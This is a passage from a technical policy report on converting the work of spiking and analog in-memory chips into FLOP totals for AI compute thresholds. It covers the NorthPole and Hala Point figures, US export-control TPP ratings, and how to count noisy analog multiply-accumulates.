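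The compute needed to train a conventional model to a given level of performance also falls as training methods improve, so a spiking model assessed in 2028 would get a lower total than the same model assessed in 2026. The abandoned US control on model weights also relied on a hypothetical training run and had a similar problem.

With a conversion factor based on performance, a spiking model that learned badly would get a low total even after an enormous training run. In Yik and colleagues' keyword test, for example, the spiking network did more work than the conventional one and was less accurate. Even if weak models should face lighter duties, a regulator who can measure performance well enough to use this factor could set a performance threshold directly and avoid the conversion.

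*Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison* instead compares networks matched by expressivity, roughly the range of functions they can represent. This avoids judging a type of network by one badly trained example. A regulator, though, is concerned with the model that a developer actually trained.

### NorthPole did not do a hundred times fewer operations

Kashif and colleagues compare IBM's NorthPole, a brain-inspired chip, with Nvidia's H100 GPU. They report that NorthPole delivers 72.7 times as many tokens per unit of energy, and infer from "synaptic events" that it needs about a hundredth as many operations for similar accuracy. If that were right, a developer could move a model to NorthPole and divide its operation count by 100.

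But both chips ran the same language model, which had 3 billion parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter for a forward pass, each token takes about 6 × 10^9 operations on either chip, leaving aside the extra work for long contexts. Multiplying by the reported speeds gives the operations per second:

| | 16 NorthPole cards | One H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences processed at once | 28 | 1 |
| Tokens per second | 28,356 | 406 |
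| Power | 672 watts | 700 watts |
| Energy per token | 0.024 joules | 1.7 joules |
| Operations per token | 6 × 10^9 | 6 × 10^9 |
| Operations per second | 1.7 × 10^14 | 2.4 × 10^12 |

The NorthPole system performed about 70 times more operations per second than the H100 at nearly the same power. The roughly 73-fold gap is in energy per operation, and a difference in the number of operations is not needed to explain it.

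The test also put the H100 at a disadvantage. Kashif and colleagues compare the GPU's lowest-latency configuration, which handles one sequence at a time, with a NorthPole system handling 28. Verhelst and colleagues explain that fully connected layers do little arithmetic per byte fetched when they process one input at a time. The H100 would have had to fetch the model's weights for every token, whereas 28 sequences can share each fetch. The H100 ran at 2.4 trillion operations per second, less than 1% of the peak speed of the older A100.

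NorthPole also probably wasn't computing with events. Kashif and colleagues present it as an event-driven chip, but in this test it used 4-bit weights and activations, so each activation could take one of 16 values, whereas a spike can take only one. The GPU versions used 16-bit activations, which helps to explain the energy gap but doesn't change the number of multiplications. Kashif and colleagues provide no log of spikes or synaptic events to check the hundredfold figure against.

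NorthPole could in principle have saved operations by skipping zero activations, but a hundredfold reduction would require about 99% of activations to be zero. In Yan and colleagues' quantized transformers, which also used low-precision activations, only about 40% to 52% were zero, so skipping them would at best halve the number of operations. The language model in the NorthPole test could have had a higher share of zeros, but probably nowhere near 99%.

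The comparison also covered inference, not training. It strongly suggests that NorthPole can be very energy-efficient, but gives little reason to think that a FLOP threshold would miss a powerful model running on it.

### Brain estimates: 1 to 100 FLOP per spike

Joseph Carlsmith faced a similar conversion problem in a 2020 report published by Open Philanthropy, a research funder now called Coefficient Giving. To estimate how much computing power would be enough to match the human brain, he had to decide how many FLOP to allow for each spike that passes through a synapse.

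Carlsmith's low estimate is 1 FLOP per spike through a synapse. A spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's potential by an amount that depends on the synapse, and a computer can model that as one addition, as a spiking chip does. He also considers artificial neurons whose activations represent firing rates. Multiplying a rate by a weight and adding the result takes 2 FLOP, but one rate covers several spikes, so each spike plausibly takes fewer. He guesses that 8-bit precision would be adequate.

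Carlsmith's high estimate is 100 FLOP. A real synapse's effect on a neuron rises and fades over time, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated that reproducing this takes 40 FLOP per spike. Carlsmith's figure covers that and leaves a margin for other things he might have missed, such as the randomness with which synapses release their chemical signals. Two experts he consulted thought that a model could either summarise the rise and fall fairly easily or leave it out.

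The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic spikes per second. If each spike counts as 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain.

The disagreement between effective and dense counts appears here too. Carlsmith's "sparse FLOPs assumption" is that a synapse requires no FLOPs when no spike arrives. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. One-millisecond steps give 10^17 to 10^18 synapse updates per second, 1,000 to 10,000 times the number of spikes. Carlsmith also warns that deciding when neurons fire could take as much compute as the synapses, because neurons need updating far more often than they spike. He cites 5 to 13 FLOP per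 millisecond for simple integrate-and-fire neurons, slightly above the four operations per update that NeuroBench assigns to a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron.

For a spiking chip, Carlsmith's reasoning supports the arithmetic factor. If the chip's synapse only adds a weight, his low estimate of 1 FLOP applies exactly. The other 99 FLOP in his high estimate account for biological detail that the chip doesn't reproduce, or for uncertainty about the brain that doesn't apply to a chip with a known design. If a chip does simulate the rise and fall of a synapse's response, its developer can count those operations directly. Under the full range, a run of 6 × 10^24 accumulates could count as anything from 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above California's.

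### Which factor to use

The arithmetic factor is the best choice for the main figure. It follows the convention developers already use for GPUs, it depends on what the chip did, and a reviewer can reproduce it from the event log. The dense-equivalent total belongs beside the main figure because it shows how much of the result depends on skipping silent connections. An energy figure is useful for checking whether an event log is plausible, but a developer shouldn't convert it into FLOP for a legal filing.

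The table gives the value of one accumulate under each factor.

| Factor | How to get the total | FLOP per accumulate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Accumulates + 2 × MACs + neuron updates | 1 | Equally capable models can get different totals |
| Dense-equivalent | 2 × synaptic operations ÷ (firing rate × time steps) | 20 in the small layer with one step; 0.44–12 in Yan and colleagues' networks | Charges for operations that no machine performed |
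| Energy | 2 × energy used ÷ energy per MAC | 0.06–0.39 for arithmetic alone; 1.7–12 with data movement | Gives efficient chips a lower total for the same training |
| Equal performance | Training compute of an equally good conventional model | No fixed value | A 1% error in matching loss changes the total by about 22% |
| Brain estimate | Synaptic operations × 1 to 100 | 1–100 | The high end pays for biology that chips leave out |

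## Weighting by precision and rating a chip

The European Commission's hardware-based estimate (N × L × H × U) requires a peak speed, H, for each kind of chip in a training run. Peak speeds are easy to find for commercial chips, but they depend on the number format. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) collects published peak speeds for more than 100 accelerators and usually plots the rate for 8-bit integers or 16-bit floating-point numbers, the formats in which most of the chips perform best. It excludes research chips and does not list Intel's Loihi 2.

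US export controls raise the same difficulty because they must compare chips that use different number formats. They use a rating called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it works with. TPP measures how fast a chip could work, so it can't replace a total for the computation used in training. But it is the most detailed official method for rating an unfamiliar chip, and it treats precision in the opposite way to the EU.

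### Calculating TPP

The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the method in the technical notes to entry 3A090 of its control list, as printed in January 2025:

TPP = 2 × trillions of MACs per second × bit length

Nvidia's A100, which performs 312 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, makes a convenient example.

1. Take the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulates. The notes assume this is the highest rate the manufacturer claims. For the A100 it is 156 trillion per second.
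2. Multiply by 2, the usual count for a MAC. This gives 312.
3. Multiply by the bit length of the larger of the two numbers being multiplied. At 16 bits, the result is 4,992.
4. Repeat for any other format the chip supports and keep the highest result.
5. If the chip has several processing units, add up their ratings.

The third step ignores the running sum, which chips often store in more bits than the numbers they multiply. A chip that multiplies 8-bit numbers and adds the products in 32 bits has a bit length of 8. By the same logic, the precision of a spiking neuron's potential doesn't affect its chip's rating.

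Some chips work faster when many of the values are zero, and their makers may advertise that higher speed. For a chip that can process both sparse and dense matrices, the notes require the dense value. If a data sheet gave 312 trillion FLOP/s for dense matrices and twice that for sparse ones, TPP would be based on the 312 trillion. This rule is important for spiking chips because their makers have good reason to advertise what they gain from skipping zeros.

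### The thresholds

Entry 3A090 combines TPP with performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area. The density limits cover small chips that a buyer could use in large numbers. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 reaches the stricter density limit of 5.92 if its area is no more than about 270 square millimetres.

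| What the rule covers | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Chips in 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800, or TPP of 1,600 with a density of 5.92 |
| Chips in 3A090.b | TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 to 5.92 |
| Case-by-case review of exports to China and Macau | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second |
| Data centres giving Chinese and certain other companies remote access | Aggregate TPP above 12,000,000 |

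The first two rows come from the January 2025 text, which was part of the rule that the government has since largely rescinded. Paragraphs a and b are older, however. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced them, and the November 2026 rule still uses 3A090 to define the chips it covers. Exporters should still check the current entry, because the November rule also amended the control list.

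The third row comes from a rule in the Federal Register (2026) that replaced a presumption of denial for chips such as Nvidia's H200. Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chip's TPP, and can do so by testing a sample from each batch. No compute threshold includes a similar check on a spiking chip's claimed speed.

The newest figure, 12,000,000, has been in force since 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that share work as a unified whole. Under older licensing instructions, which CustomsMobile reproduced in August 2026, an aggregate is the sum of each chip's TPP. On that basis, about 2,400 A100s would reach the threshold.

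### Neural processors and 'neural computers'

A note to 3A090 lists the kinds of chip the entry includes, among them "neural processors" and "in-memory processors". But the entry itself applies to integrated circuits with one or more "digital processing units". A digital spiking chip such as Loihi 2 easily fits that description and would need a licence if it were fast enough. The list isn't exhaustive. *A Growing Yard*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that ordinary processors (CPUs) are missing from it but would trigger the licence requirement if they exceeded the thresholds.

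Analog in-memory chips are harder to classify. Most have some digital circuits, for example to control the array, so they may well contain a digital processing unit. It is unclear from the notes whether the multiplications in the analog array then count towards TPP or only those in the digital part. An exporter could argue that the array isn't a digital unit. A regulator could answer that the list would be unlikely to mention in-memory processors if their main function didn't count.

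The entry for complete computers, 4A090, expressly includes analog and hybrid computers. This gives the regulator some support, but a computer falls under 4A090 only if it contains a chip that meets the limits in 3A090, so coverage still depends on the chip. Industry surveys rate analog chips by operations per second. Reuther and colleagues, for example, include products from Mythic, Aspinity and AIStorm on the same scale as GPUs. Assigning a number of bits to an analog multiplication is a separate problem.

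A third entry, 4A004, has no speed threshold. It covers 'neural computers', meaning devices designed to mimic neurons and distinguished by hardware that can "modulate the weights and numbers of the interconnections" based on earlier data. The January 2025 text requires a licence for some destinations on national security grounds, with an exception for shipments worth up to $5,000.

The definition depends on what the hardware can change, so it seems to separate chips that learn from chips that only run finished networks. Loihi 2 supports learning on the chip, and Intel describes its design as having "sparse and continuously changing connections", which is close to the definition's wording. IBM's TrueNorth, whose networks must be trained elsewhere, is a weaker match. A neuromorphic machine could therefore need an export licence even if its TPP were tiny. Checking 4A004 first may save its maker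 the TPP calculation.

### Should an 8-bit operation count for less?

A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second and one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second both have a TPP of 4,800. The Commission's guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so the first chip would accumulate training compute twice as fast as the second.

The two rules have different purposes. An export official has to rate a chip before anyone knows which format the buyer will use. If halving the precision doubles the speed, multiplying by bit length gives the chip the same rating in both formats. The Commission looks at a planned or finished training run. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers may finish sooner, but the model still has the same number of parameters and training tokens, so counting every operation equally, whatever its precision,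 gives the same total.

This means that nobody can convert a TPP rating into H without knowing the format used in training:

operations per second = TPP ÷ bit length × 10^12

A data centre at the new TPP limit of 12,000,000 could perform 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second at 16 bits. At 50% utilisation, it would need about ten months to reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP. If its chips had the same TPP at 8 bits, it would need about five months at that precision, and a regulator who knew only the TPP could not tell which figure applied.

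Researchers who compress neural networks use measures that depend more strongly on precision than TPP does. In its simplest form, a count of *bit operations* multiplies the bit length of the weight by the bit length of the input and sums the products over all MACs. *Arithmetic computation effort*, which researchers apply to networks that mix several formats, uses the same product. The product is a reasonable guide to how much hardware a multiplication needs because the multiplier circuit grows roughly in proportion to both lengths.

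| One operation | Equal counting | TPP for a trillion per second | Bit operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weight × 16-bit input | 2 | 32 | 256 |
| 8-bit weight × 8-bit input | 2 | 16 | 64 |
| 4-bit weight × 4-bit input | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 8-bit weight added for one spike | 1 | 16 | 8 |

The last row assumes that TPP treats the addition as a MAC. The notes define a MAC as D = A × B + C, and the conditional addition that Cheng and colleagues describe has this form, with B equal to 0 or 1. TPP uses only the bit length of the longer input, so the operation gets the same rating as an 8-bit multiplication even though the spike is 1 bit. A stricter reader could argue that a circuit that can only add performs no MACs and so has a TPP of zero. In bit operations, the 1-bit input reduces the value to one eighth that of an 8-bit MAC.

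For spiking networks, the Bit Budget multiplies the number of time steps by the bit lengths of the weight and the spike. With 8-bit weights, eight steps of 1-bit spikes have a budget of 8 × 8 × 1 = 64, the same as one pass with 8-bit inputs. But the spiking version may carry much less information. If only the number of spikes matters, eight steps can convey nine values, while an 8-bit number can take 256.

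These measures are useful for designing chips, but a developer shouldn't use them to reduce a total for a legal filing. The conversion requires a reference precision, and no rule specifies one. For the hypothetical run of 6 × 10^24 accumulates with 8-bit weights, the bit operations convert to 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP measured against 8-bit MACs, 3.8 × 10^23 against 16-bit MACs, and 9.4 × 10^22 against 32-bit MACs. The last figure is below even the Commission's indicative criterion for general-purpose models. A developer training on GPUs can't reduce its FLOP count because it used 8-bit numbers, and the same rule should apply to a spiking run.

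There is also an argument against counting low-precision operations in full. US officials dropped an earlier formula for rating computers partly because it counted short operations, which could overstate scientific capability by a factor of two, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). This concern is weaker for neural networks, which often work well at low precision.

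### Rating Hala Point

Hala Point, which is at Sandia National Laboratories, processes 380 trillion 8-bit synapses per second, according to Intel. The Next Platform's *Sandia Pushes the Neuromorphic AI Envelope with Hala Point Supercomputer* (2024) reads these as synaptic operations, which works out at about 0.33 trillion per second for each of the 1,152 chips. Loihi 2 can multiply as well as add, so one synaptic operation can count as one MAC:

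TPP per chip = 2 × 0.33 × 8 ≈ 5.3

The threshold in 3A090.a is about 900 times the chip's rating. If the incoming values were 16 bits long instead of 8, the rating would double to 10.6, which would make no practical difference. All 1,152 chips together have a TPP of about 6,100, only slightly more than a single A100. It would take nearly 2,000 such machines to reach 12,000,000, and even then the new data-centre control might not apply, because its licence requirement covers exports of chips and computers that already meet the thresholds, and a chip rated at 5 does not.

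For the EU method, the same speed gives an H of about 6.6 × 10^11 operations per second per chip, or 7.6 × 10^14 for Hala Point, if each synaptic operation counts as 2 FLOP. Using ordinary spikes would halve both figures. The table shows how long Hala Point would need at full use, with 100 FLOP per operation as the upper end of the brain estimates.

| Basis for the machine's speed | FLOP per second | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
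|---|---|---|---|
| 1 FLOP per synaptic operation | 3.8 × 10^14 | 8 years | 830 years |
| 2 FLOP per synaptic operation | 7.6 × 10^14 | 4 years | 420 years |
| 100 FLOP per synaptic operation | 3.8 × 10^16 | 30 days | 8 years |
| Intel's 20 petaops | 2 × 10^16 | 58 days | 16 years |

Counting neuron updates could shorten these times. If each of the machine's 240 trillion neuron operations per second is a complete update that takes four arithmetic operations, they add 9.6 × 10^14 FLOP per second, more than the synaptic operations add at 2 FLOP each. With both running at full speed, the machine would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 180 years. If a "neuron operation" is a single arithmetic step, it would take about 320 years. Hala Point also has over 2,300 conventional processors for supporting work, and a developer would have to count any training run on them.

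### Where the 20 petaops come from

The last row of the table uses Intel's other figure for the same machine, 20 quadrillion operations per second (20 petaops) on conventional deep neural networks. That is 53 times the number of synaptic operations per second. The Next Platform calls this figure an "equivalent" for sparse networks, and a footnote on Intel's page describes the test in enough detail to reconstruct it.

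The test network had 14,784 layers of 2,048 neurons. If every neuron connected to every neuron in the next layer, the network would have about 62 billion weights. Intel removed 90% of them, leaving 6.2 billion. It also used sigma-delta neurons, which send a message only when their value has changed enough, and about 10% of them were active at a time. Each pass therefore used only about 1% of the possible connections, or about 620 million.

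The 20 petaops are almost certainly a dense count, which includes all the connections that the test network skipped. Each synaptic operation then stands for 100 connections and therefore 200 FLOP. On this reading, the chips performed about 100 trillion synaptic operations per second, or 26% of the machine's stated maximum, which is plausible. If the chips had actually performed all 20 petaops, at two operations per MAC, they would have run at 10,000 trillion MACs per second, 26 times that maximum.

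Intel's efficiency figure of 15 trillion operations per second per watt also counts skipped connections. Without them, it falls to 0.15 trillion.

Even a regulator who preferred a dense-equivalent total would have reason to reject this one, because it counts weights that Intel had deleted. An ordinary language model's parameter count includes only parameters that exist. Under that convention, the test's count would still include the silent neurons but not the deleted weights. The rate would drop to 2 petaops, and the time to reach 10^25 FLOP would rise from 16 years to about 160.

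TPP would exclude the 20 petaops too, because its notes require dense values. A network without any zeros could run no faster than 380 trillion synapses per second, which gives each chip a TPP of 5.3. The notes also require the manufacturer's highest claim, which on its own would give a TPP of about 140, but the instruction to use dense values is more specific. Loihi 2 is far below the threshold with either figure, but whether a spiking chip 40 times faster needed a licence would depend on which one was used.

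A reviewer should also check that H and U come from the same kind of count. Intel's test used about 26% of the machine's synaptic capacity, so an H of 7.6 × 10^14 with a U of 26% gives 2 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The 20 petaops figure was measured in use, so multiplying it by 26% would discount idle capacity twice. Treating it as a peak would hide that most of the operations never took place. The test also fed the network random noise and involved no training, so the figure is no evidence of how fast Hala Point could carry out a learning rule or a backward pass.

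### Larger machines and whole clusters

Hala Point was the largest neuromorphic system when Intel announced it in 2024, but newer machines support more neurons. Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey, announced in August 2025, has 960 Darwin3 chips, more than 2 billion neurons and more than 100 billion synapses. The same year, SpiNNcloud, which sells SpiNNaker 2 machines, announced a system for Leipzig University with about 650,000 processor cores, enough to simulate about 10 billion neurons.

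Neither description is enough to calculate H. The number of synapses measures how large a network the machine can hold, while H depends on how often it can use each one. At its maximum speed, Hala Point processes each of its 128 billion synapses about 3,000 times a second. If Darwin Monkey could process its 100 billion synapses at the same rate, it would perform about 3 × 10^14 operations per second, slightly less than Hala Point, even though Darwin Monkey has nearly twice as many neurons. SpiNNaker 2 simulates synapses in software, so a regulator would need to know the speed of the particular program.

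These machines are also very small compared with the clusters regulators have had in mind. Executive Order 14110, now revoked, required reports on clusters housed in one data centre, connected by a fast network, and with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second. Such a cluster could in theory reach the EU threshold in 28 hours. About 130,000 Hala Points would be needed to match it at 2 FLOP per synaptic operation, or 5,000 if each machine were rated at 20 petaops.

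The order's threshold counted operations equally at every precision, so a cluster that was twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 could have crossed it through its 8-bit speed alone. Converted to TPP, 10^20 operations per second is 1.6 billion at 16 bits and 800 million at 8. The November rule's limit of 12,000,000 is at least 65 times lower than either figure. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose that limit to restrict remote access to computing power that could train or run advanced models, whereas the order only required owners of very large clusters to report them.

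## Counting analog multiply-accumulates

An analog in-memory chip has no counter for multiplications, so its maker calculates the number from the size of the array and how often the chip can read it. Makers use different conventions, and published ratings of the same IBM chip range from 16 trillion to about 2,000 trillion operations per second depending on which one is used. A reviewer has to find out how a rating was calculated before using it as H, the peak speed in the European Commission's hardware-based estimate.

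### From one device to a full read

Suppose a wire collects current from two devices with conductances of 10 and 30 microsiemens. If the chip applies 0.2 volts to both, Ohm's law gives currents of 2 and 6 microamps. Many chips keep the voltage fixed and represent each input by the length of the pulse. With pulses of 100 and 50 nanoseconds, the devices pass charges of 0.2 and 0.3 picocoulombs, and the wire collects 0.5 picocoulombs in total. The circuit has multiplied each weight by its input and added the products without producing either one as a separate number.

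*A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes IBM's HERMES Project Chip. Each of its 64 cores has a 256 × 256 array of weights. According to *Kernel Approximation using Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024), circuits in each core turn 8-bit inputs into pulses of proportional length. A converter on each of the 256 output lines measures the current and converts it to a 12-bit number.

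The usual count for one read of an array is rows × columns:

256 × 256 = 65,536 MACs, or 131,072 operations

All 64 cores together perform about 8.4 million operations per read. The chip's peak rating of 63.1 trillion operations per second therefore implies one read every 133 nanoseconds.

This method counts weights rather than devices. Each weight on the IBM chip uses four devices, two for positive values and two for negative ones, because a conductance can't be negative. Counting devices would quadruple the total, even though the chip does no more useful arithmetic.

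Counting every stored weight can also overstate the number of MACs. *MEGATRON* (Nadalini, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer phase-change chip that stores eight sets of 512 × 512 weights but uses only one set at a time. One read therefore performs 262,144 MACs, an eighth of the number of stored weights.

The count should include multiply-accumulates with zero inputs. On the IBM chip, a zero input adds no current, but the read takes just as long and the converters still run. The operation is therefore closer to a GPU multiplying by zero than to a spiking chip skipping a connection.

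### Splitting a multiplication into bits

Some chips handle only one bit of each number at a time. Suppose the input is 5 (binary 101) and the weight is 3 (binary 11). The chip stores the two weight bits in neighbouring columns and feeds in the three input bits over three reads. Each column returns 1, 0 and 1. A digital circuit then gives each result its place value and adds them up:

(1 + 2) × 1 + (0 + 0) × 2 + (1 + 2) × 4 = 15

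The chip in *A Microprocessor implemented in 65nm CMOS with Configurable and Bit-scalable Accelerator* (Jia, Tang and colleagues, 2018) splits multi-bit multiplications into 1-bit products, a method known as bit-slicing. Its array has 2,304 rows and 256 columns, so one read performs 589,824 MACs on 1-bit numbers. With 4-bit weights and inputs, each weight takes up four columns and each result needs four reads, so the array averages 36,864 MACs per read.

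The chip's advertised speed of 4.7 trillion operations per second is for 1-bit numbers. The speed falls to about 0.3 trillion at 4 bits and about 0.07 trillion at 8 bits. A developer should use the figure for the format used in training. A digital 8-bit multiplier also combines 64 one-bit products internally, but its data sheet lists them as one multiplication.

### Active rows and converters

Shanbhag and Roy (2022), in *Comprehending In-memory Computing Trends via Proper Benchmarking*, tried to put such ratings on a common scale, using data from more than 50 publications. For each chip they record how many rows are active in one read, how many bits of each input and weight the read handles, and the resolution of the converters. They then express speed in 1-bit operations:

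1-bit operations per second = 2 × input bits × weight bits × active rows × converters ÷ time per read

The number of active rows matters because some chips can't read the whole array at once. Le Gallo and colleagues note that chips storing one bit per device sometimes read as few as four rows at a time to limit errors. A 256-row array would then need 64 reads to multiply by the full matrix, and counting rows × columns for every read would overstate the total by a factor of 64.

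Converter resolution mostly affects accuracy. In Jia and colleagues' chip, the sum of 2,304 one-bit products can take 2,305 values, but an 8-bit converter can distinguish only 256. The result is exact if no more than 255 inputs contribute. Switching off the other rows to guarantee this would cut the chip's speed to about a ninth.

Shanbhag and Roy calculate the number of bits needed to preserve a sum exactly by adding the input bits, the weight bits and the base-2 logarithm of the number of inputs. If the IBM chip's weights have 4 bits, it needs 8 + 4 + 8 = 20 bits, but its converters provide only 12. MEGATRON needs 21 bits and gets at most 11. Shanbhag and Roy found similar shortfalls throughout their sample of chips based on SRAM, the fast memory used in ordinary processors. Designers rely on neural networks to tolerate the resulting errors.

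Resolution can also affect speed, which makes it risky to convert a rating from one format to another. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator*, rate one array in two formats:

| | Low precision | High precision |
|---|---|---|
| Input, weight and output bits | 1, 2 and 1 | 7, 4 and 7 |
| Trillion operations per second per mm² | 27 | 0.014 |
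| The same in 1-bit operations | 54 | 0.39 |

The array is about 1,900 times slower in the high-precision format. The product of input bits and weight bits rises only 14-fold, from 2 to 28, so converting to 1-bit operations still leaves a gap of almost 140-fold. Shanbhag and Roy's formula doesn't adjust for output precision, which may account for much of the gap. A developer who trained in the high-precision format would need a speed measured in that format.

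### One IBM chip, seven ratings

The IBM chip can read its arrays in two modes. One-phase mode uses positive and negative voltages to handle all four sign combinations of input and weight at once. Four-phase mode handles each combination separately and always applies the voltage in the same direction. Four-phase mode is more accurate but about four times slower.

The table combines these modes with the main counting conventions. It also shows how long one chip would take to reach the EU threshold at each rating, though IBM designed the chip to run networks that have already been trained.

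| Convention | Trillion operations per second | Time to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| One operation per array read, one-phase | 0.00048 | 660 million years |
| One operation per MAC, one-phase | 31.6 | 10,000 years |
| Two operations per MAC, one-phase | 63.1 | 5,000 years |
| Two operations per MAC, four-phase | 16.1 | 20,000 years |
| 1-bit operations, one-phase, 4-bit weights | 2,019 | 160 years |
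| 1-bit operations, four-phase, 4-bit weights | 515 | 620 years |
| 1-bit operations, four-phase, 3-bit weights | 386 | 820 years |

Nadalini and colleagues calculated the 2,019 figure in a comparison of chips by multiplying 63.1 by 8 input bits and 4 weight bits. This combines the speed of one-phase mode with the precision of four-phase mode. Le Gallo and colleagues ran all their accuracy experiments in four-phase mode and left high precision in one-phase mode to future work. If a reviewer wants a 1-bit figure, 386 to 515 is better supported.

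At two operations per MAC, the IBM chip has a fifth of the speed of an A100 GPU. Its listed 2,019 trillion operations per second is more than six times the A100's 312 trillion, but the IBM figure is in 1-bit operations and the A100 figure is for 16-bit numbers. In 1-bit operations, the A100 would score about 80,000 trillion per second, roughly 40 times the IBM chip's figure.

The useful ratings for a training total are 63.1 trillion in the faster mode and 16.1 trillion in the slower one. The slower mode's four phases together produce only one matrix product, so counting each phase as a full read would wrongly raise its rating to about 64 trillion.

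Even with the right peak speed, estimating a chip's total operations requires a measured utilisation. Le Gallo and colleagues ran an image-captioning network that filled 97% of the chip's weights. One step of the network's main component took 1.43 microseconds. Even if that step had used every weight in the network, the chip would have performed about 5.7 trillion operations per second, or 9% of its one-phase peak. The true share was lower because some of the weights belong to a separate output layer. Multiplying the chip's peak speed by its hours of use would therefore overstate the number of operations at least elevenfold.

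Other networks don't fill the arrays. An image classifier used 1.87 million of the 4.19 million weights, so counting full arrays would more than double its operation count. Counting the weights the network uses and how many times it uses each one is safer.

### How precise is a conductance?

An analog weight has no fixed number of bits. Le Gallo and colleagues estimated its effective precision by programming random weights into every core and sending in 2,048 random sets of inputs. They compared the outputs with a double-precision calculation, then worked out what weight precision would give a digital chip errors of the same size. The equivalent precision was about 3 bits when one device held each weight, and between 3 and 4 bits when up to two devices did.

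Other work gives similar figures. MEGATRON's weights have an effective precision of 4 bits. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) cites a 2024 paper that puts the maximum precision of resistive memory at around 4 bits when the chip writes each weight without checking the result.

Effective precision also changes with time. The conductance of phase-change memory drifts after programming:

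G(t) = G(t₀) × (t ÷ t₀)^−ν

Here t₀ is the time of the first measurement and ν sets the rate of drift. If ν were 0.05, conductance would fall by 29% by t = 1,000 t₀. Rescaling the chip's outputs can correct for drift that affects all the weights equally. But each device drifts at a slightly different rate, so some error remains and grows.

Shanbhag and Roy prefer to measure accuracy at the output. They use a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of the correct results divided by the variance of the errors. They cite research suggesting that 10 to 40 decibels, depending on the network, is enough to keep several image classifiers within 1% of their floating-point accuracy. Halving the errors adds about 6 decibels, roughly the same as adding one bit of precision, so the range spans about five bits. Few of the chip papers they reviewed reported the ratio.

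### Should a noisy product count in full?

A noisy 4-bit product should still count as one multiplication, just as a low-precision product does on a GPU. Networks that use noisy products can also be nearly as accurate as those that use precise ones. IBM's image classifier reached 92.81% accuracy on the chip, compared with 93.67% in software. Nadalini and colleagues simulated a 135-million-parameter language model with 4-bit weights and MEGATRON's measured noise, and found no significant loss of accuracy on three benchmarks.

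The main objection to counting analog operations in full is that enough noise makes arithmetic worthless, so a fast but inaccurate array could get an impressive rating. That is a good reason for makers to publish accuracy alongside speed, as Shanbhag and Roy recommend. It is a weaker reason to discount a training total, because GPU developers also have to count computation that did not improve the model.

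A discount would also need a reference precision, which no rule supplies. Whatever the reference, it would reward a developer for using noisier hardware.

Some chips could reduce random noise by repeating a read and averaging the results. Four reads would halve the noise but still produce only one matrix product, so the developer should count the product once and disclose the repetition. The Commission's exclusion for recomputed activations offers some support for this, although it covers work repeated to save memory rather than to reduce noise.

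### Counting the pulses that change a weight

IBM's team trained its networks in software and then wrote the weights to the chip. To write a weight, the chip resets all four devices, sends a programming pulse, checks the conductance and adjusts the next pulse. It repeats this up to 30 times. Storing an array's 65,536 weights could therefore take almost 2 million pulses. These pulses should not count as training compute, since they only copy weights that a conventional computer has already produced.

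When a chip learns in the array, each training example involves three operations per layer. The chip first reads the array forwards to get the outputs. It then reads the array in reverse, applying voltages to the columns and collecting currents from the rows, to pass the error back to the previous layer. Finally, it changes each weight in proportion to the input on its row multiplied by the error on its column, a pattern known as an outer product.

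An array can perform all these multiplications in parallel. The chip sends random pulses along the rows and columns, with more frequent row pulses for larger inputs and more frequent column pulses for larger errors. A single pulse is too weak to change a device's conductance, but two that arrive together change it slightly. The number of coincidences depends on the product of the two pulse rates, so each weight changes by about the right amount on average.

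Suppose a 256 × 256 array uses ten time slots for an update, with a 50% chance of a pulse on each row in each slot and a 20% chance on each column. The pulses will coincide at a given device 10% of the time. The update would then have these average counts:

| What the developer counts | Total for one update |
|---|---|
| Pulses sent | 1,792 |
| Weights that change at least once | 42,700 |
| Nudges to individual devices | 65,536 |
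| Operations in the mathematical update | 131,072 |

The mathematical update is the best choice of what to count. Doubling the number of slots would double the pulses and nudges, even if the chip halved each nudge to keep the average weight change the same. GPU developers also count the whole update, including weights that don't change because the adjustment is too small for the number format. With two reads and one update, the layer needs 393,216 operations per training example, which matches the standard six per parameter.

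*Local learning with imperfect analog synapses* (2026) cites mixed-precision training, in which a digital processor typically calculates the weight changes and stores them until they are large enough to write to the analog array. The developer can count the processor's calculations directly but should leave out the pulses that write the result, because including both would count the same update twice.

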